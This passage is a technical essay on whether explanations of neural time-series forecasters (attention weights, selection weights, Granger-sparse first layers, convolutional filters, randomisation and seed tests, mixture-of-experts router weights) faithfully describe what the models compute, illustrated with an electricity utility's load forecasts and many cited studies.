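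The rise of 0.0417 is still informative because it was not guaranteed. In the text classifiers, removing the most attended part often left the label unchanged. This model clearly depends on the output of its attention layers, but how much varies greatly across the variables it forecasts. The error for arterial oxygen saturation rose by a factor of 131, while the error for the liver enzyme ALT rose by 43 per cent. Increases as large as the first suggest that the altered layer may be producing wild values, not just losing information. Switching off both attention layers, so that the model repeats the last measurement, would provide a useful reference point.

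The latest measurement bypasses attention completely. Joshi and Hauskrecht write the forecast as this value plus a correction from each of the two layers. For the patient with high lactate, the latest value was 16.96 and the corrections were 4.13 and 0.24, giving a forecast of 21.33. About 80 per cent of the forecast therefore came from a path that the attention map doesn't show, and the map's weight of 0.17 on lactate greatly understates how much the latest lactate reading contributed.

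The equations also limit how doctors could read these maps. The queries depend only on which variable the model is forecasting, and the keys depend on when each variable was last measured and whether earlier measurements exist. The measured values enter only through the value vectors, so two patients with the same tests at the same times would get identical attention maps, even if one had normal lactate and the other a dangerously high level. Joshi and Hauskrecht explain the weights in the high-lactate case by the physiology of a critically ill patient, for example by linking bicarbonate to the build-up of acid. Training may have picked up a real link between the variables across many patients, but this patient's high lactate had no effect on the weights.

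## Tests on data whose true structure is known

Nobody knows exactly which past readings a real city's load depends on, so nobody can check whether a heat map of them is correct. Researchers therefore generate data from a rule they choose. Suppose the utility's engineers create an artificial load in which every hour equals 0.8 times the load 24 hours earlier, minus 2 megawatts for each degree of temperature, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. A correct map for forecasts one hour ahead should highlight the temperature and the load 24 hours before the hour being forecast, and nothing else.

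Planted structure has two limits. First, the forecaster may not have learned the rule, so a map that misses it may still be faithful, as with PatchTST's flat attention on the series with a hidden rule. The forecast error helps detect this. In the utility's example, no model can have an average error below 10 megawatts, so a model that comes close has learned nearly everything there is to learn. Second, when several inputs carry the same information, a low error doesn't show which of them the model used.

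Artificial data are also usually tidier than real data. The inputs often vary independently, the noise has a simple form and every relevant variable is present. A method that passes such a test may still fail on readings from a real grid.

### Selection weights on artificial load data

In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) tested the Temporal Fusion Transformer on artificial data as part of validating their own model, SHAPformer, which can forecast from any subset of its input groups. Each of the 120,000 samples contains two weeks of hourly load, and the models receive the first week and predict the second. Every sample has its own random daily curve. Saturdays and Sundays follow damped versions of it, and any day has a 10 per cent chance of being a holiday with the Sunday pattern. The month adds a small seasonal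 shift, and a slowly drifting input scales the load up or down. The models also receive two inputs of pure noise.

To turn the known rule into a percentage for each input, Hertel and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the data generator itself, as if it were a model. They held some inputs at their actual values, drew new values for the others 1,000 times and averaged the resulting loads. An input's contribution is how much that average changes when the input is also held at its actual value. They added up the absolute contributions over many samples, converted the totals to percentages and compared these with the results of each explanation.

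| Explanation | Model it explains | Forecast error | Average error in importance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection weights | Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.059 | 8.04 |
| KernelSHAP | Standard Transformer | 0.059 | 11.09 |
| PermutationSHAP | Standard Transformer | 0.059 | 7.98 |
| WindowSHAP | Standard Transformer | 0.059 | 5.41 |
| Exact Shapley values for groups of inputs | SHAPformer | 0.060 | 1.64 |

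The Temporal Fusion Transformer had learned the task, since its error of 0.059 was only slightly above the 0.05 standard deviation of the noise that the generator adds. The model produces one list of weights for past inputs and another for future inputs, but Hertel and colleagues report that neither list resembled the true importances, nor did a linear combination of the two. The model also gave some weight to the noise inputs.

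A softmax always gives noise inputs a little weight. This may not harm the forecasts if later layers discard the noise vector, but a reader of the chart would still see an importance percentage next to an input that has no importance.

The table's results for KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP make the verdict less clear. One did worse than the selection weights and the other only marginally better, even though both estimate Shapley values by changing inputs and rerunning the model, which should make them more faithful than a list of internal weights. Sampling error may explain part of these weak results, and so may the unrealistic inputs these methods create, such as a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon.

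The reference explanation is true to the data, in the sense of Chen, Janizek and colleagues, rather than to any model. Whenever the past load is known, the calculation also treats the calendar and last week's scaling as known, because the load contains information about them. The past load therefore gets credit for information that a model could equally well take from its calendar inputs. A model that reads the time from its hour-of-day input would lose marks for an explanation that correctly reports this. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation true to such a model would differ from their reference.

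SHAPformer has an advantage in this test because its training hides each group of inputs half the time. It therefore learns to estimate the expected load from only some of them, and the reference uses the same expectation. The low error of 1.64 shows that this training worked, but it is weaker evidence that Shapley values beat selection weights in general. The method also requires more computation as groups are added, because the number of subsets doubles with each one, reaching 16,384 for the 14 groups in this experiment.

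The mismatch is therefore strong evidence against reading the selection weights as a description of the data, but weaker evidence against reading them as a description of the model. Calculating Shapley values for the same trained Temporal Fusion Transformer would distinguish between these two readings. Until someone does, the best supporting evidence is the near-chance score that Zheng and colleagues found on planted events, though they multiplied the selection weights by attention first.

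### What an exact zero proves

Some learned weights do support a firm conclusion. The clearest example comes from research on Granger causality. Series $j$ Granger-causes series $i$ if the past of $j$ improves forecasts of $i$ beyond what the past of the other series provides. Despite its name, Granger causality is about prediction, so the utility's appeals to save power might Granger-cause load even though they don't raise it.

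Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, look for this dependence in the first layer of a neural forecaster:

$$h_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} W^{k} x_{t-k} + b\Big)$$

Here $x_{t-k}$ holds the values of all series $k$ steps ago, $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity, and column $j$ of $W^k$ holds the weights on series $j$. If that column contains only zeros at every lag, each value of series $j$ is multiplied by zero as it enters the network, so changing series $j$ changes neither the hidden vector $h_t$ nor anything that later layers compute from it. This holds for every possible input, so it needs no erasure test and no filler. It requires that series $j$ has no other path into the network, such as a skip connection.

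A nonzero weight does not prove that an input influences the forecast. Suppose that two hidden units both compute $\text{ReLU}(2x_j)$, and the next layer multiplies one by 0.5 and the other by $-0.5$. Their contributions cancel for every value of $x_j$, although both first-layer weights are 2. A nonzero weight may also lead to a unit whose ReLU always outputs zero. Tank and colleagues state formally that zero weights are sufficient but not necessary for an input to have no influence. The size of a nonzero weight is even less informative, because a network can shrink the weights in one layer and enlarge those in the next without changing its output, as it can with filters.

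Ordinary training almost never produces exact zeros, so Tank and colleagues add a penalty on the length of each series' whole group of first-layer weights, $w_j$. After every gradient step, their algorithm shrinks each group:

$$w_j \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\tau}{\|w_j\|}\Big)\, w_j$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the step size times the strength of the penalty. With $\tau = 0.1$, a group of length 0.3 shrinks to 0.2, while a group of length 0.08 becomes exactly zero. The penalty also discourages weights that cancel each other out, which makes the remaining weights somewhat more meaningful. Each target series has its own network because, in a shared network, a series that matters for one target would need nonzero weights, and those weights couldn't show which other targets it doesn't affect.

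One test of the network used the Lorenz-96 equations, a simplified climate model in which each variable's rate of change depends on its own value and on three neighbours. The recovered links were scored by AUROC, the percentage probability that a true link ranks above a false one, so 50 is chance. With 500 time steps, the plain version of the network scored 95.7 on a mildly chaotic system and 86.5 on a more chaotic one. With 1,000 steps, the scores rose to 99.1 and 92.0. A version built from LSTMs did worse on the milder system and better on the more chaotic one. It had the highest AUROC of the methods compared on five sets of simulated gene measurements, each with 100 series and only 966 time points.

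These scores come from trying many penalty strengths, whereas someone with real data has to choose one. On a linear series with known lags, a strength of 0.01 produced false links and lags that were too long, while 0.037 recovered the structure almost perfectly. Too strong a penalty would also remove real links. A zero weight would then correctly show that the model ignores an input, even though that input does affect the series.

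### Attention as a map of connections

Attention weights don't come with the same guarantee, because they are never exactly zero, but they might still be higher for true links than for false ones. Lu, Tabassum and colleagues checked this in *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics* (2023), using 160 simulated networks of 5 to 40 neurons in which they knew every connection. Their Transformer used recent membrane voltages to predict those of the next millisecond.

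Lu and colleagues designed the model to make its attention readable. In the encoder, which processes the past, a neuron's positions could attend only to that neuron's own history. One neuron's past could therefore affect another neuron's forecast only through the decoder's cross-attention, where positions for the future attend to positions for the past. They summed the cross-attention weights over time steps and heads, averaged them over test windows and ten separately trained models, and compared the result with the true connections. The attention map did about as well as a standard linear Granger test with 5 or 10 neurons, and clearly better with 20 or 40.

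This is the most favourable result for attention on planted structure, but the set-up favoured it. Lu and colleagues averaged ten models because attention maps from different random starts usually differed, so a single model's map may be worse. Their score treated excitatory and inhibitory connections alike, which suits attention weights because they have no sign, and it left out each neuron's dependence on itself. They compared attention with a linear method, not with gradients from the same Transformers. The attention maps did contain information about the connections, but gradients might have contained more.

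Mahesh, Vashisht and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Transformers with Sparse Attention for Granger Causality*, also start from the idea that attention weights indicate causal links, but their method doesn't read links off the weights. One attention layer selects 10 of the last 20 time steps, and a second combines the variables. After training, they mask one variable at a time and measure how much the errors grow:

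$$\ln \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{masked}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{full}}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the forecast errors. On 80 artificial linear datasets with 4 to 10 variables, the average AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is moderate support for an erasure test inside the attention layer, and says nothing about the brightness of a cell. Because the mask acts before the softmax, it also raises the weights on all the remaining variables, so the growth in error mixes two effects.

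The linear baseline was weak, scoring between 0.47 and 0.67. Each dataset had only 150 time steps. With 10 variables and 20 lags, a plain autoregression has to estimate 200 coefficients for each target from 130 usable time steps.

### Gradients and attention from the same models

A direct comparison comes from Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*. They trained Transformers to predict the next values of artificial series, and then tried to recover which past values each series depended on, both from attention and from gradients. They support the use of gradients with a theorem that rests on four main assumptions:

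- Hidden influences may exist, but they must not connect the target to past values that aren't among its direct causes.
- No series affects another within the same time step.
- The look-back window is long enough to include every direct cause.
- Effects never cancel exactly, so each direct cause leaves a trace in the data.

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true distribution of the next value $y$ given the whole window $x$. Under these assumptions, the past value $x_j$ is a direct cause of $y$ if and only if

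$$H_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} \log p(y \mid x)\right)^2\right] > 0$$

To prove this, first suppose $x_j$ isn't a direct cause. Then the distribution of $y$ doesn't change with $x_j$ once the direct causes are known, so the derivative is zero everywhere. Conversely, if $H_j$ is zero, $y$ is independent of $x_j$ given the rest of the window, and the assumption about cancellation rules that out for a direct cause.

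If $y$ is a function $f(x)$ plus Gaussian noise of constant variance $\sigma^2$, the derivative of the log-density is $(y - f)/\sigma^2$ times $\partial f / \partial x_j$. Squaring and averaging gives

$$H_j = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right]$$

so the average squared gradient of a perfect forecaster picks out the direct causes.

The title overstates what the theorem proves. The theorem describes the true distribution, so it applies to any model that has learned that distribution, and attention weights don't appear in it. A small convolutional network performed about as well as the deep Transformer in many of the paper's own tests. The theorem also requires inputs that can vary separately, which rules out a load that repeats exactly every day.

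In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, which multiplies each input by a modified gradient, and keep the highest-scoring candidates for each target. Their published precision and recall imply that they kept three, the intended number of causes per series in the simulated data, which someone with real data wouldn't know. On ten linear series, the recovered links had an F1 score of 0.95. The score ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 on four kinds of nonlinear data. It was 0.60 with ten hidden variables, and at most 0.30 on series that switched between ten sets of links.

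A low score could mean that the model hadn't learned the links or that the relevance scores described the model inaccurately. To check the second possibility, Wang and colleagues shifted each input by one standard deviation and recorded the change in the prediction. These changes correlated strongly with the relevance scores on both linear and nonlinear data. This suggests that the relevance scores reflected what the models computed fairly well, and that much of the shortfall arose because the models hadn't fully learned the links.

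Attention weights revealed little about the links in four-layer Transformers, but in one-layer Transformers they identified the links much more accurately and agreed better with the relevance scores. In the nonlinear and long-range tests, however, relevance scores recovered the structure better from the deeper models. A developer who chooses a single layer for a readable attention map may therefore get a model that has learned less of the structure.

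The likely reason is the mixing of positions that Brunner and colleagues measured in BERT. A single layer avoids this mixing, and Lu and colleagues prevented it by restricting the encoder. The text classifiers also fit this pattern, since attention did best in the models that processed each word separately.

Mixing can't explain everything, because the Temporal Fusion Transformer applies its selection weights before its LSTM combines the hours, and those weights failed on the artificial load. Overlap between inputs is a likely further cause. Each simulated neuron received its own random current, so no neuron's history could fully replace another's. In the load data, the hour of day, the weekday and the past load share much of their information, and a model can divide its weight among them in many ways. This explanation is less certain than mixing, which was tested by comparing one layer with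 four on the same data. No experiment here varied the overlap between inputs while keeping everything else fixed.

Gradient methods need the same scrutiny before anyone uses them to judge attention. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) placed informative values at chosen time steps and in chosen variables of artificial series. They applied many attribution methods to recurrent networks, convolutional networks and Transformers, and found that the methods generally could not reliably identify which variable mattered at which time. They traced most of the failures to the methods not separating the effects of time and variable, and got much better maps by scoring each time step first and then the variables within it. Their task was classification, but the result still weakens the argument that attention must be wrong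 because a gradient map of the same window looks different.

### Planted patterns in filters

For filters, the best tests with planted patterns come from genetics. A DNA sequence is a string written in an alphabet of four letters, and proteins called transcription factors attach to it at short patterns known as motifs. Many papers print the first-layer filters of a network trained on DNA and present them as the motifs it has learned. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, tested this claim by planting motifs of 12 transcription factors in 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters. The networks had to report which of the 12 were present.

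All the networks in the table below had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 letters wide. They differed in max-pooling, a step that divides a filter's output into windows and keeps only the highest value in each. Koo and Eddy adjusted the pooling after the second layer so that the final layers always received the same number of inputs.

| First pooling window | AUROC | Filters matching a planted motif | Filters matching any motif in a database |
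|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 0.7% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 0.7% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 12.7% | 45.3% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.0% | 88.7% |

The networks were almost equally accurate, but their filters had little in common. The filters differed because pooling discards positions within its window. Suppose one filter detects GTG and another CAC. With a small window, the second layer can distinguish CAC just before GTG from CAC just after it, so it can assemble the whole motifs CACGTG and GTGCAC. With a window of 20 letters, it can't recover the order, so the first layer has to learn whole motifs for the network to predict accurately.

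Further experiments support this account. In the network without early pooling, 84.7 per cent of the second-layer filters matched a planted motif, so the network had learned the motifs in a layer that most papers don't examine. Koo and Eddy then kept the small window of 2 but narrowed the second-layer filters to a single position, so they could not assemble parts. About three quarters of the first-layer filters then matched planted motifs.

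The last column of the table shows that a picture can match a known pattern that is not in the data. With a window of 4, nearly half of the filters matched some motif in a standard database, but only about one in eight matched a motif that was in the data. A researcher who didn't know which motifs had been planted would have counted the other matches as successes. Forecasting researchers take the same risk when they treat a familiar daily or weekly pattern as confirmation.

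Koo and Eddy also found that the number of filters devoted to a motif didn't reliably indicate its importance. The task favoured no motif, so they attribute the differences in filter numbers to how easily training finds each motif from a random start. Even a filter that holds a whole motif doesn't show how much the network relies on that motif or how the network combines it with others.

They also plotted letter frequencies rather than raw coefficients. For each filter, they collected the stretches of test sequence that activated it most strongly and counted how often each letter occurred at each position. The utility could do the same by averaging the stretches of load that activate a filter most. That would avoid some of the trouble with arbitrary scale and sign and show what the filter responds to in real load. But if the forecaster represents a morning peak as a combination of several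 short rises and falls, no first-layer picture will contain the peak.

On real DNA, the readable design with 30 filters and a window of 25 was less accurate than the network without early pooling, with an AUROC of 0.903 against 0.918. With 120 filters, the readable design reached 0.920. It is unclear whether its filters stayed readable, because the match rates printed for the larger networks are identical to those from the artificial data.

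The nonlinearity matters as well as pooling. In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) changed the nonlinearity after the first layer and found that an exponential function produced recognisable motifs more consistently than the usual choices. The networks with the best test accuracy were not necessarily the easiest to interpret.

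## Randomisation and repetition tests

Koo and Eddy could tell which filters matched a motif in their data because they had planted the motifs. The patterns in a real series are not known in advance, but a researcher can compare the trained network's picture with one drawn the same way from a network that has learned nothing. If the two look alike, the trained network's picture is no evidence of what that network learned.

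*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar result for BERT with random weights, where some internal values correlate with whether a film review is positive. A standard correction for testing many values at once removes that result. The correction doesn't help when a pattern is far stronger than chance but no stronger than in a random network.

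### Scrambling the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such tests for heat maps of image classifiers. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and redraws the map for the same image. They randomised the whole network, then layers in sequence from the output down, then each layer on its own.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains the same architecture on them until it exceeds 95 per cent accuracy on the training set. The network can reach that accuracy only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels can't explain how images relate to their labels.

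Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative gradients at each ReLU, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector that uses no trained model.

The outline of a bird stayed visible in maps from integrated gradients and from the product of gradient and input, even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network. The ranks of values in the old and new maps also remained correlated when they ignored the signs, but the correlation fell to zero almost immediately when they included them. The outline survives because multiplying an image by random numbers leaves its bright and dark regions recognisable.

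The same would happen with a map of a linear forecaster's contributions. If load is 200 megawatts above average at 18:00 and 5 above at 09:00, random coefficients of similar size make the evening cell about 40 times as bright. If the map showed only absolute values, it would then have a peak every evening, whatever the model had learned.

### What the critics found

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reported in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the weight test disagrees with erasure tests. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 photographs. Guided backpropagation, which fails the weight test, found the influential regions much better than plain gradients, which pass it.

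One reason is the similarity measure. A common choice, SSIM, compares matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps. It multiplies a score for how close their averages are by a score for how closely they vary together. The second score is

$$\frac{2\,\text{Cov}(A, B) + C}{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) + C}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Pure noise has a covariance of about zero with any other map, so this score is tiny and the maps count as very different. A method that outputs noise would therefore pass easily, and gradients of deep networks are noisy.

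A partly randomised network also keeps some of its old behaviour. Skip connections carry information around the random layers, and strong signals from the intact layers tend to dominate. Suppose a random layer receives two groups with the same number of signals, but the signals in one group are ten times as strong. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has only about a 3 per cent chance of matching it. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same too. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

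The order of randomisation matters even more for attention maps. A forecaster computes its first-layer attention before any later layer runs, so randomising from the output down leaves that map unchanged until the last steps, although the forecasts may have become nonsense long before. The map therefore can't show how the later layers use the attention output. Randomising only the query and key matrices does change the map, which counts as a pass. But Liang and colleagues found that PatchTST's error hardly changed even when they made its attention uniform, so a map can pass this version of the test and still matter little to the forecast's accuracy.

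Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a correct map of a trained network may look like a map of a random one. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the damage. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. It also passed when they placed two photographs side by side and let only one determine the label. They accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but suspect this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

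Recent papers still use the weight test, but with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls it a complementary diagnostic and cites its shortcomings. For SplitLRP, one of the methods the paper tests, the maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00. But the paper randomised only the network's last three layers, so part of that similarity may be legitimate. The choice of correlation can also change the result. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the same pairs of maps looked more alike by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. The reverse can happen when most cells in the maps are near zero, because the shared background raises the rank correlation.

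### Daily stripes without training

For attention on periodic data, a short calculation shows what an untrained model's map looks like. Let $z_\tau$ be the load at hour $\tau$, measured from its average in standard deviations, and suppose that it repeats exactly every 24 hours. An untrained layer multiplies the load by one random vector, $a$, to get queries and by another, $b$, to get keys. Without position codes, the score between hours $t$ and $\tau$ is

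$$s_{t\tau} = \frac{(a z_t)\cdot(b z_\tau)}{\sqrt{d}} = c\, z_t z_\tau, \qquad c = \frac{a \cdot b}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Since $z_{\tau+24} = z_\tau$, the scores also repeat every 24 hours, and so do the attention weights. This is true for any $a$ and $b$, trained or random.

Suppose load follows a sine wave that peaks at 18:00, and $c = 0.5$, an ordinary value if the entries of $a$ and $b$ have a variance of 1. For a query at 18:00, each 18:00 reading gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of each 06:00 reading. The four 18:00 readings in the 96-hour window get 8.9 per cent of the attention in total, compared with 4.2 per cent under uniform weights. The heat map shows four evenly spaced stripes. If $c$ is $-0.5$, the stripes move to 06:00.

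Position codes weaken the effect. If the model adds a code $p_\tau$ to each hour's vector before computing keys, the weights of the same hour on successive days have the ratio

$$\frac{\alpha_{t,\tau+24}}{\alpha_{t\tau}} = \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot (p_{\tau+24} - p_\tau)W_K}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

With an exponent of 0.1, the two weights differ by about 10 per cent and the stripes remain clear. With an exponent of 2, they differ as much as peak and trough did, and the stripes may be hard to see. Noise in the load has less effect. In this example, if Sunday's 18:00 reading is 0.2 standard deviations above Saturday's, its weight is only about 15 per cent higher.

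Patches can even create a cycle that the data don't have. If each patch covers 16 hours and patches don't overlap, a patch that starts at midnight is next repeated exactly three patches later. The untrained map then repeats every 48 hours, and a reader might look for a two-day rhythm in the city's electricity use.

So the useful comparison is between the trained model and several untrained copies of it, on the same window and with the same colour scale. Suppose the trained model gives the four 18:00 readings 10 per cent of its attention. That is 5.8 percentage points above uniform, but the untrained layer in the example was already 4.8 points above, so training would be needed to explain only the remaining point. An untrained map with equally strong stripes wouldn't show that the trained model ignores the daily cycle, since the pattern an untrained model produces by default may also be the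 correct one, as in the pictures of single digits. To distinguish a learned pattern from the default, the utility could train the same architecture on artificial load that depends on the reading seven hours earlier, and check whether the stripes move.

Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, measured such a baseline in language models. They first calculated the cosine similarity between each attention head's output and the current position's own value vector. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the average was 0.340, which looks like a strong preference for the position's own content. When they used the value vector of a random earlier position instead, the average was still 0.198. Across nine models, this baseline accounted for 48 to 63 per cent of the similarity measured with the position's own vector.

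Verbal explanations have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used a classifier to score how well short descriptions of a language model's internal features predict where a concept appears in text. Trained and randomised models had scores much closer to each other than to the score of a control that should perform at chance.

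Scrambling a forecaster's targets takes more thought than shuffling class labels. If the utility pairs each window with the load that followed some other window, a linear model has nothing to learn from the readings, so its fitted coefficients shrink towards zero. But if all windows end at midnight, the scrambled targets keep the usual daily shape, which the model can learn as a constant. This version tests whether a map reflects anything beyond the average day. If windows end at different hours and the shuffling ignores this, the targets lose the daily cycle as well. A flexible network might memorise either kind of scrambled target, but training usually stops when held-out error no longer improves, which would interrupt the memorising. The utility would have to turn off early stopping to repeat the test as Adebayo and colleagues designed it.

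### A test on a weather forecaster

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, ran the weight test on a trained forecaster, but they tested integrated gradients rather than internal weights. Their model passes information along a graph of points on the globe and predicts the weather from two past states. They studied its forecasts of temperature and rainfall just after Hurricane Laura made landfall in 2020, and randomised all the weights at once, using five seeds.

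Their main improvement is a set of controls. They compared the trained model's map with maps from random models, and also compared the random models' maps with each other. The random models' maps had something in common, which must come from the architecture and the input. The trained model's map resembled them less than they resembled one another. The same was true for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for 50 with very large errors.

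Lucatelli and colleagues also compared each map with the input. The spatial patterns had almost nothing in common, but the ranking of variables partly followed the size of the input values. This could mean that the method favours large inputs, so they removed whole variables and measured how much the forecast changed. The attribution scores predicted those changes better than input size did. The removal test links the map to the forecast, which randomisation can't do. However, they used only one trained model, so their results don't show whether a second training run would give the same map.

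### Training the same model again

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained text classifiers like those of Jain and Wallace ten times each, changing only the random seed, and compared the attention maps for each text. In one pair of runs, both models classified a sentence correctly and with high confidence while attending to completely different words. On average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important words differed between seeds. They found similar patterns with 100 seeds.

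That range may sound worse than it is. For lists of top words, the paper uses the Jaccard distance, the share of words on either list that are not on both:

$$J = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two models each highlight 19 of the utility's 96 hours and have 12 in common, 7 of each model's 19 hours (37 per cent) are missing from the other's list, but the Jaccard distance is 54 per cent. If the published range refers to this distance, then 25 to 43 per cent of each model's top words were missing from the other's list.

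The instability was low for sentences from film reviews and high for diabetes records, in line with Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight runs. Gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input, were unstable in much the same way as the attention maps. The models themselves may therefore have relied on different words, rather than the problem being specific to attention maps.

Madhyastha and Jain reduced the differences between runs by averaging the network's parameters throughout training and restarting each pass over the data from the average. In one comparison, this cut the divergence between attention maps by about 60 per cent. Averaging makes separate runs produce more similar models, which helps anyone who wants a reproducible map, but it doesn't test whether the maps are faithful.

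### Attention trained to be stable

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, tried to build stability into the explanation. Their replacement weights $\tilde{w}$ have to give nearly the same predictions as ordinary attention and mostly agree with it on the top $k$ words. They must also satisfy

$$D\big(y(x, \tilde{w}),\; y(x, \tilde{w} + \delta)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \|\delta\| \le R$$

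where $y$ is the prediction, $D$ measures the difference between two predictions, and $\delta$ is any disturbance of the weights up to size $R$. Training searches for the most harmful disturbance and then adjusts $\tilde{w}$ to resist it.

SEAT did make the attention weights more stable. With a recurrent network, they varied less across seeds than ordinary attention weights on film reviews and hate speech. When Hu and colleagues added slight noise to a word's vector in the film-review sentences, the divergence between attention maps was 0.019 for ordinary attention and less than a millionth for SEAT. We can conclude little from this figure alone, because a map that was the same for every text would have a divergence of zero.

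The conditions are an odd definition of a better explanation. If ordinary attention highlights the wrong words, an explanation that agrees with its top $k$ repeats the mistake. The stability condition also requires that changing the weights barely changes the prediction, so a model that ignored its attention weights would meet it perfectly. Jain and Wallace counted this insensitivity as evidence against attention as an explanation.

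The better evidence for SEAT is its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, which beat those of ordinary attention for all three model types and all four datasets tested. As with the Diversity LSTM, these results support reading the modified model's weights as an explanation of its predictions, but they leave the original model's attention map unexplained.

### Stable but wrong, unstable but right

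A picture can be stable across runs and still be wrong, because the runs share the same architecture and data. The untrained stripes appear for almost any seed, and DLinear's maps would partly repeat from run to run because all coefficients start at the same value. Basavaraj and Kumar give an example of a repeatable measure that had little relation to behaviour. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, their alignment measure ranked the heads almost identically on two separate sets of documents, with a correlation of 0.991. Its correlation with the effect of removing the aligned component was $-0.025$, and it remained close to zero after correcting for noise in the effects. In GPT-2, the same measure had a correlation of 0.462 with the effects, so the measure has to be checked for each model.

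A picture of a model's weights can be accurate even if it changes with the seed. If load repeats exactly from day to day, one linear forecaster may copy Saturday and another Sunday, and each weight matrix describes its own model perfectly. Madhyastha and Jain assume that the factors behind a decision should be about the same for every seed. That is a reasonable demand for claims about electricity load or about what this kind of model usually learns, but not for an engineer who wants to know why the one model in the control room predicted a high peak.

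Erasure can help separate the two cases. If two runs of the utility's model highlight different hours, a researcher can erase the first model's top hours from both models' inputs, then do the same with the second model's top hours. If each forecast changes more when its own model's top hours are erased, the maps differ because the models use different hours. If both forecasts respond mainly to the same hours, at least one map is misleading. The three runs on Panama's load data gave quite different attention maxima, and this experiment could have shown whether the models also used different hours.

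*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing the two randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient for a method to count as an explanation. "Necessary" is too strong for a single window, where a correct map can match the untrained model's map. The table lists the conclusions each result supports.

| Test | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The map changes, so it depends on learned parameters. The forecast may still not depend on what it highlights. | The map stays the same, so it is no evidence of learning on this window. The model may still use the pattern. |
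| Scrambled targets | The map changes, so it depends on how past windows relate to later values. It may still misrank the inputs. | The map stays the same, so it can't be evidence that the model learned that relation. |
| New seeds | The map repeats, so the pattern doesn't depend on one random start. It may come from the architecture. | The map varies, so one run can't support a claim about the data. It may still be faithful to its own model. |

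## Router weights in mixture-of-experts models

Router weights are stronger evidence than attention weights in one respect. When a model keeps only its highest-scoring experts, the others add nothing to that layer's output. The weights therefore show which experts were used in a forecast, but not whether using different experts would have changed it.

### Two identical experts

Suppose the utility's forecaster has two experts, and the router gives them the weights $g$ and $1-g$. The output is

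$$y = g\,E_1(x) + (1-g)\,E_2(x) = E_2(x) + g\,\big(E_1(x) - E_2(x)\big)$$

If both experts compute the same function, the gap in the last bracket is zero and $g$ has no effect. The router could still send every window before a working day to expert 1 and every window before a weekend to expert 2. The heat map would then show a clear split between the experts, but swapping them would not change any forecast.

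Trained experts are rarely identical, but the formula also shows how much a weight matters when they differ. If the experts forecast 1,000 and 1,004 megawatts, moving $g$ from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the result by 3.2 megawatts. If they forecast 900 and 1,100, the same move changes it by 160. A routing plot therefore needs the gap between the experts' outputs printed beside it. (Where the surviving weights don't add up to 1, as in Seg-MoE, their total affects the output, but how identical experts divide that total still doesn't.)

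Router weights can be ambiguous even when the experts clearly differ. Suppose two linear experts have matrices $B_1$ and $B_2$, and the router always gives one customer the mixture $0.7B_1 + 0.3B_2$ and another customer $0.3B_1 + 0.7B_2$. A second model could use those two mixtures as its experts and give each customer one expert with a weight of 1. Both models make the same forecasts, but plots of their router weights suggest that the customers share much of their processing in the first model and none in the second.

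### Load balancing

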